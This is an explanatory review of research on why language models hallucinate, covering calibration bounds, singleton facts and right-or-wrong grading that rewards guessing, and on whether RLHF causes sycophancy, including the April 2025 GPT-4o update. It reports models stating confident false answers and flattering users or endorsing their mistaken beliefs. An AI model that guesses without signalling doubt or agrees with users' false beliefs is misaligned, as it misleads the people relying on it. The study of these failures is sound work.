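The theorem compares writing a statement with judging one. Take a finite set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal{V}$) and the rest false ($\mathcal{E}$), and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. In the judging task, half the examples are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can do this task: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and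 colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in what the model writes, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate at judging validity ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text.

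Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the model has no information about it. One date is valid and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Half the examples in the judging test are valid, and the model gets all of those wrong, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. No date is above the cutoff, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, and the model's real error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

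The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. The model writes each false statement above the cutoff with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but that statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the judging test. Each such misjudgment therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing false statements as to its error rate on the test. Below the cutoff, the model gives each valid statement very little probability. If the model is calibrated, statements below the cutoff must still receive as much total probability as they have in the training text, and most of it goes to false ones.

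A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the bound because the model's $\delta$ is large. If the training text always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a sentence that the text never uses, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore constrains only roughly calibrated models.

Base models should be calibrated, because the next-token loss pushes $\delta$ toward zero. If the statements above the cutoff had too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down would lower the loss, so training would tend to do that. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, as predicted, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. Assistants have also gone through reinforcement learning, so the bound may tell us little about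 them.

The proof doesn't depend on attention, tokens or left-to-right order. If the explanation is right, a different architecture trained to match the same text would make the same kind of error.

### Facts that appear once

How well a model can judge statements depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much the model is missing. If 20 of the last 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook were each the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the model has never seen.

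With $N$ training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and the last term allows for chance. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, and that the model is perfectly calibrated.

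| Birthday statements in the training text | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues write in their summary that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Their bound approaches 20% as the training text grows. They also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact for large texts.

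The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a million statements include 200,000 people mentioned once and 10,000 celebrities who share the other 800,000, then 95% of the people appear only once. The errors may not be about those people, since a model could memorize every date it has read and still give wrong dates for people it has never read about. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

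*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in Nature, discusses invented references, most of which the singleton rate doesn't explain. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on publishers' sites, personal pages and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must cause most of these errors. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

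"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes miscounted letters to poor models, and it lists false statements in the training text and problems too hard to compute as other causes of error. Facts that appear only once in the training text are therefore one cause among several, even in the paper's account.

### What happens when researchers vary how often facts appear?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by changing the training text. Its simplest models, bigrams, predict each item in a list from the one before it. They were trained on 10,000 movie facts, each naming an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose steadily from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose. The bound subtracts miscalibration,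 so a rate of 50% doesn't contradict the theory.

They then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, varying the share of facts seen once from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated more when facts were repeated less. Because the researchers controlled the data, this is causal evidence. But their method changed how often every fact appeared, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a fact once from the effect of seeing it two or three times.

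The theory also predicts that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, with little change in its recall of facts. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Calibration alone doesn't explain why timing matters. The smaller effect is probably the better guide to current assistants, because their design is closer to GPT-2's.

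In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They tested the models on results published after the models' training data ended. The more training facts appeared only once, the more correct new answers the models gave.

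That result challenges the original theory's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that under this assumption, a model would almost never state a new truth. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but patterns in chemistry make some unseen formulas much more plausible than others. In their revised theory, if each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model produces on average one false candidate for every discovery. A high singleton rate in such a field therefore predicts more new statements, of which only some are false.

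### What "inevitable" means in the theorems

The singleton result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). In the title, "must" applies to calibrated models and arbitrary facts, and "hallucinate" has a technical meaning. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and a hallucination is any other statement. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true sentence that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

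Das and Srivastava also ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Under the same assumptions, they prove that any model, calibrated or not, that gives probability to statements outside its training text will, with high probability, produce some false ones. More training data alone doesn't prevent this. A model could avoid it by only repeating what its training text contains, but it would then be a very limited assistant.

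In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to show that for any model, one can construct a question-answering task on which it hallucinates. They defined hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a correct answer that some program could compute, so even "I don't know" counts. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that such failures can be extremely rare, and proved that enough good training data can make their probability negligible.

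According to Kalai and colleagues' review, other theorems show that a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover all valid ones. A narrow model can therefore avoid errors. Their example is a program that answers using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain.

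"Calibration" has two meanings in this debate. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame confident hallucinations on miscalibration, meaning that the confidence a model expresses doesn't match how often it is right. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's result, which concerns the probabilities a model assigns. A model that gives 365 dates equal probability is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but miscalibrated in the other sense if it then states one of those dates without any sign of doubt.

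### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. Under right-or-wrong grading, $L$ is zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly.

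| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model should answer only when its expected score is positive, so the penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, as some human exams do, and adding it to the main benchmarks rather than creating separate hallucination tests. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false claims.

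The arithmetic is certain, but the 2025 paper only argues that it explains how real models behave, and includes no experiment on this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Developers don't usually train directly on leaderboard scores, but the claim is that they end up favoring models that guess because they choose data, methods and finished models partly by those scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) blames reward models as well as benchmarks, though Kalai and colleagues' review covered only benchmarks.

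The Nature paper compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models answered the questions once without added instructions and once with an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction to guess | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
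| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain questions, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it was wrong almost four times as often. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. This confirms that a model that guesses can rank above a more careful one on accuracy. But OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so the incentive to guess didn't decide the outcome in this case.

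### What happens when the grading changes?

In the main experiment of the Nature paper, the researchers tested a remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5.

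The remedy improved every model's score when the question stated a penalty of 1 and when graders applied that penalty without telling the models, so the penalty made the difference even when it wasn't announced. The remedy also raised accuracy when the instructions said there was no penalty, but for that condition the researchers had changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That version would be expected to help with or without a stated scoring rule.

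Announcing the penalty made models abstain more in nearly every case, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered. The stated rules alone therefore don't explain their guessing. Either training had made them prone to guessing, or they overestimated how often they were right.

Not all models guess whenever they can, either. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, when given no confidence threshold for answering, abstained once its confidence fell below about 39%. A model that always behaved as if it were taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers would have a threshold of zero.

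These tests change the input to a model that has already been trained. To find out whether grading causes the habit, researchers have to change the reward during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied between runs. At the start of training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the penalty was below 2.34.

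| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems the model declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | at least 99% (both runs) |

Before this training, the model declined 2% of problems. Changing only the penalty moved it from almost never declining to almost always declining, which is good evidence that a training reward can control guessing. At a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. At 9.36, its accuracy never reached the required 90%, and it eventually declined even the problems it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. The penalty changed how often the model answered, but the model did not learn to tell hard problems from easy ones.

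*KARL* (2026) also found that a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, while a reward of 1, 0 and −1 could lead a model to abstain on everything. The common training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average. Once every answer is "I don't know", they all score the same, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

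The collapse isn't inevitable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the model then abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Always abstaining would maximize the expected score under this reward, yet the model still answered almost half the questions. Training doesn't always reach the highest-scoring policy, so showing that guessing scores best doesn't prove that a model will learn to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

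No published experiment appears to have changed how the main leaderboards are graded and then measured whether developers released models that guess less. The training results support the claim that rewards affect how often models guess, but it is still untested whether public benchmarks are the main reason models still guess.

### Why do leading models differ so much?

Differences between models offer another test. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates models independently, created a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that describes it, models have to answer from memory, without search tools. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

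$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

The rate is how often a model guessed on the questions it didn't get right. It leaves out lucky guesses, and it isn't the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives wrong answers to 10 of the other 20 has a rate of 50%. One that gets 20 right and gives wrong answers to 16 of the other 80 has a rate of 20%, even though it made more errors.

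In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

These models all learn by predicting tokens, and their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. A component they share may be necessary for hallucination, but it can't explain why one model guesses on 4% of the questions it misses and another on 59%. The virus in Mackie's influenza example likewise doesn't explain differences among the people exposed to it. The comparison between models isn't perfectly controlled, because they miss different questions and a more accurate model may be left with harder ones. This alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

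Even a single model's rate can vary. Artificial Analysis also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort, though it may not have used the same version of the test for both. The SimpleQA results above are a clearer example. By the same formula, GPT-5-mini's rate was 25% on plain questions and 98% when it was instructed to guess, although its knowledge and pretraining were the same both times.

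A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

This evidence counts against the stronger claim that public benchmark grading forces developers to release models that guess. It doesn't refute the theorem about pretraining, which concerns base models. The broader idea that rewards shape guessing fits the spread among models well, since developers can reward abstention to different degrees in their own training. However, they publish too little about that training for outsiders to check whether they do.

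### Fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know

Some researchers trace hallucination to fine-tuning, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If developers fine-tune a model on answers it couldn't have learned in pretraining, it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has a basis for the answer. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning PaLM 2-M, a Google model, on short questions and answers. They first checked which questions the model could already answer, then varied how much of the training set consisted of questions it couldn't.

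The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more errors on questions about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. These added errors therefore came late in training, and stopping early avoided many of them. Kalai and colleagues cite the same study as showing that hallucination can first fall and then rise during such fine-tuning.

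Also in 2024, Katie Kang and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning instead of the share of such questions. They found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. When they replaced those answers with "I don't know", the model tended to say that instead. Unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning therefore cause hallucination only when they are paired with confident answers.

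Miao and Kearns fine-tuned models on invented biographies, so all the facts were new to the models, yet the models hallucinated less when the facts were repeated more often. New facts seem to do most harm when they appear too rarely for a model to learn them properly. All three studies used models far smaller or older than today's, and current developers don't disclose how much unfamiliar material they include in fine-tuning.

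### Does reasoning training increase false claims?

OpenAI's April 2025 system card, or safety report, for o3 and o4-mini gave results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more false ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the three models also differed in size and data.

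A later chart from OpenAI compares models on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies that a model writes. Without web browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims were false and 37.7% of o4-mini's, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. But only 3.7% were false for gpt-5-thinking, a newer reasoning model, so reasoning training alone is not enough to cause a high rate.

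The reward in that training may matter more than the reasoning. Many developers train reasoning on problems with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. This is the same right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize, but here it is used to train the model directly. Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao reported in 2025 that such standard training could reduce a model's refusals to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When they made unanswerable math problems 10% of the training data, the models largely went back to refusing such questions and lost little accuracy on answerable ones.

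## Does the RLHF reward cause sycophancy?

RLHF rewards responses for scoring highly under a learned model of human preferences, not for being correct, and people may prefer to hear that they are right. In the simplest version of this explanation, pretraining doesn't reward flattery, so sycophancy appears only once developers train on human preferences. If so, models should show little sycophancy before RLHF and much more after it.

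### Were models sycophantic before RLHF?

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In each prompt, a user revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research and then asked a multiple-choice question about it. The questions had no correct answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would match it only by chance.

Larger models matched the user's view far more often than smaller ones. But a thousand steps of RLHF changed the measure of sycophancy by less than five points, and the 22-billion-parameter models became, if anything, less sycophantic as RLHF went on.

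Perez and colleagues suspected that sycophancy comes from the pretraining text, because people in the same online discussion often hold similar views. If a forum thread opens with a liberal post, the replies are more likely than average to be liberal, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce that pattern. Larger models may do this more because they are better at predicting which answer goes with which user.

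Later papers have not always described this result accurately. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) cite the result in one passage as showing that RLHF increases sycophancy. In another, they write that RLHF "does not reduce (and sometimes increases)" sycophancy, which is closer to what Perez and colleagues found.

In 2023, an independent researcher ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and got a very different result. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and its successor, davinci-002, 53.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

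Readers and the researcher considered several explanations for the mismatch:

- **The measure.** The rerun averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues counted how often that answer was the more probable one. Using their measure gave very similar results.
- **The prompt.** The original prompts ended with words like "I believe the best answer is", which the rerun had left out. Adding them raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% and lowered that of davinci-002 to 52.6%.
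- **The model with "0 steps" of RLHF.** In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model already trained to act as if it had just read 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Such a model might agree with users before any RLHF. But Perez replied that the 2022 study did not use this step.

That leaves the pretraining text as a likely reason. People mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, so two base models could learn different habits. Neither company has published its training text, so outsiders can't check this.

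Google's models behaved like Anthropic's. When Wei and colleagues asked PaLM base models the same kinds of questions, sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. This form of sycophancy can therefore arise without RLHF, although pretraining didn't produce it in OpenAI's base models.

OpenAI's fine-tuned models aren't clear evidence that reinforcement learning causes sycophancy either. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on examples that people had written or rated highly. Human approval influenced the choice of examples, but there was no reward model to optimize. OpenAI had used the same general method to train text-davinci-001, which was much less sycophantic.

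### What human raters reward

The preference data provides evidence that the reward plays some part. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train preference models. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used these features to predict which response the human rater had preferred, and were right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

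Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses. Agreeing with the user therefore makes a response more likely to be preferred when all else is equal, but the effect is modest and other features can offset it.

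To see what a model learns from such data, Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the preference model used for Claude 2. They first used best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N rose to 32, the selected responses became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

As Anthropic instead used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 against the same preference model, Claude 2 repeated more of the users' mistakes about poems and adjusted its feedback more to whether users said they liked the text. The effect of a reward therefore also depends on the optimization method and the starting model.

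Sycophancy was already present when this reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out. But failing to remove sycophancy is different from creating it, and their phrase "driven in part" is loose enough to cover both.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested a preference model on responses to 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates how much it favors agreement, because the sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the user's mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic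 response 45% of the time.

Human raters, too, chose the explained correction less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so some may have been fooled by a persuasive falsehood rather than pleased by agreement. More careful fact-checking would help only with raters being fooled.

### How training can amplify a small preference

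In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user, and let $p$ be the base model's probability of agreeing.

Developers usually set up RLHF to raise the reward $r$ while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives a response $y$ the probability

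$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. In effect, training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, $w = e^{\beta r}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new agreement rate is $\mathbb{E}[Aw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the base model's responses. Subtracting the old rate, $p = \mathbb{E}[A]$, gives

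$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[A] - p = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Aw] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, w)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights. Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. When $\beta$ is small, $w$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so

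$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[A] - p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Suppose the base model agrees 40% of the time, agreeing responses score 0.5 higher than corrections on average, and $\beta$ is 1. Agreement then rises by about 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, from 40% to about 52%. If every agreeing response scores exactly 0.5 more than every correction, the full formula gives 52.4%.

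Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the result also depends on how often the model agreed with users before RLHF. The table uses the full formula, again with the same reward gap between every agreeing response and every correction.

| Agreement before training | After weak optimization (β × gap = 0.5) | After strong optimization (β × gap = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 94% |
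| 40% | 52% | 99% |

In this idealized model, a reward can't create agreement in a language model that never agrees, but strong optimization can make rare agreement the usual response. Pretraining and the reward jointly cause sycophancy, so neither accounts for a fixed share of it.

Average rewards predict whether agreement rises or falls only when optimization is weak. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 5. Agreeing responses then average 1 and corrections average 0.25. If 40% of responses agree at the start, weak optimization ($\beta = 0.1$) raises agreement to 41.6%. Stronger optimization ($\beta = 1$) lowers it to 18%, because it gives the few excellent corrections much more weight.

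The reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a rater prefers one response to another with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\text{difference}})$, where the difference is between the two responses' scores. A gap of 0.5 then means that raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' data, six percentage points above an even split, corresponds to a gap of about 0.24. At $\beta = 1$, that gap would raise agreement from 40% to 46%.

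### Does the reward predict which answers become more sycophantic?

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models of up to about 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

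They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because scores on one model's responses predicted the direction of change in another. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Corrections received a higher reward than agreement on most prompts, so these results don't support the idea that reward models simply prefer agreement. Some of the measured preference for agreement may also be a preference for style. The researchers generated one set of responses with instructions to support the user and the other with instructions to put accuracy first, and a reward model might score the first set higher for its more encouraging tone.

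Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. If $\bar w$ is the average weight of each kind of response, the penalty that just prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\bar w_{\text{agree}}}{\bar w_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and agreement stays at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising. But it is designed to keep agreement at the base model's level, not to lower it.

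The researchers have not tested the correction in training. The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman showed in 2024 that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy in best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the model on the penalty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o provided a natural experiment. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25, 2025, and it made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

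OpenAI first gave a single cause, saying in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

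One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, one part of the reward encouraged sycophancy while another restrained it, so whether the reward causes sycophancy depends on which part is meant. OpenAI also found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

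The thumbs ratings fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect rewards to favor agreement most when people rate responses to their own prompts, because users who hold a false belief may prefer to see it confirmed. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, whereas Sharma and colleagues' raters judged responses to other people's misconceptions.

But OpenAI made several changes at once and reversed them all together. The episode is strong evidence that the update caused the extra sycophancy, though it doesn't show how much came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI has not published retraining ablations of the changes that would separate their effects.

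The episode also shows how sycophancy can pass a developer's checks. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

### Instruction tuning and a fix that leaves the reward alone

Training can also increase sycophancy without a preference reward. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model. The researchers suspect that the models followed both users' opinions and their instructions because the fine-tuning data didn't teach them to distinguish the two, but they did not test this by changing the instruction data.

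In preliminary tests, they found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard. ChatGPT was trained with RLHF, so RLHF isn't enough to cause this form of sycophancy either. Sharma and colleagues did find other forms in the models behind ChatGPT, which suggests the result depends heavily on the test.

Wei and colleagues also tested models on 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. They could answer correctly without the user's opinion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these errors.

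To reduce sycophancy, the researchers wrote training examples in which a user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer. They turned labeled data from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a fictional user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random. For each model, they removed claims that it couldn't judge correctly without the user's opinion, since otherwise the model might learn to agree or disagree at random.

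After a short round of fine-tuning, every model except the smallest rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the user thought, even though the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model started agreeing with every false sum. On questions of opinion, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. For the 8-billion-parameter model the drop was 8.8%, about a third of the increase that instruction tuning had caused.

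The fix worked without changing a preference reward, but that is only weak evidence of where the sycophancy came from. Teaching a model to ignore opinions could help whether it learned to follow them from online discussions, instructions or raters.

One commenter in an online discussion claimed that reinforcement learning was the cause of sycophancy, but retracted the claim after others pointed to results like these for base models. The commenter admitted having assumed that base models were much less sycophantic than most turned out to be, and concluded that later training strengthens some kinds of sycophancy in some models but has little effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

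### Is sycophancy one behavior?

The results may conflict partly because researchers use "sycophancy" to describe several behaviors, such as repeating a user's political opinion, abandoning a correct answer and praising a poor poem. A change in training could affect one of these without affecting the others.

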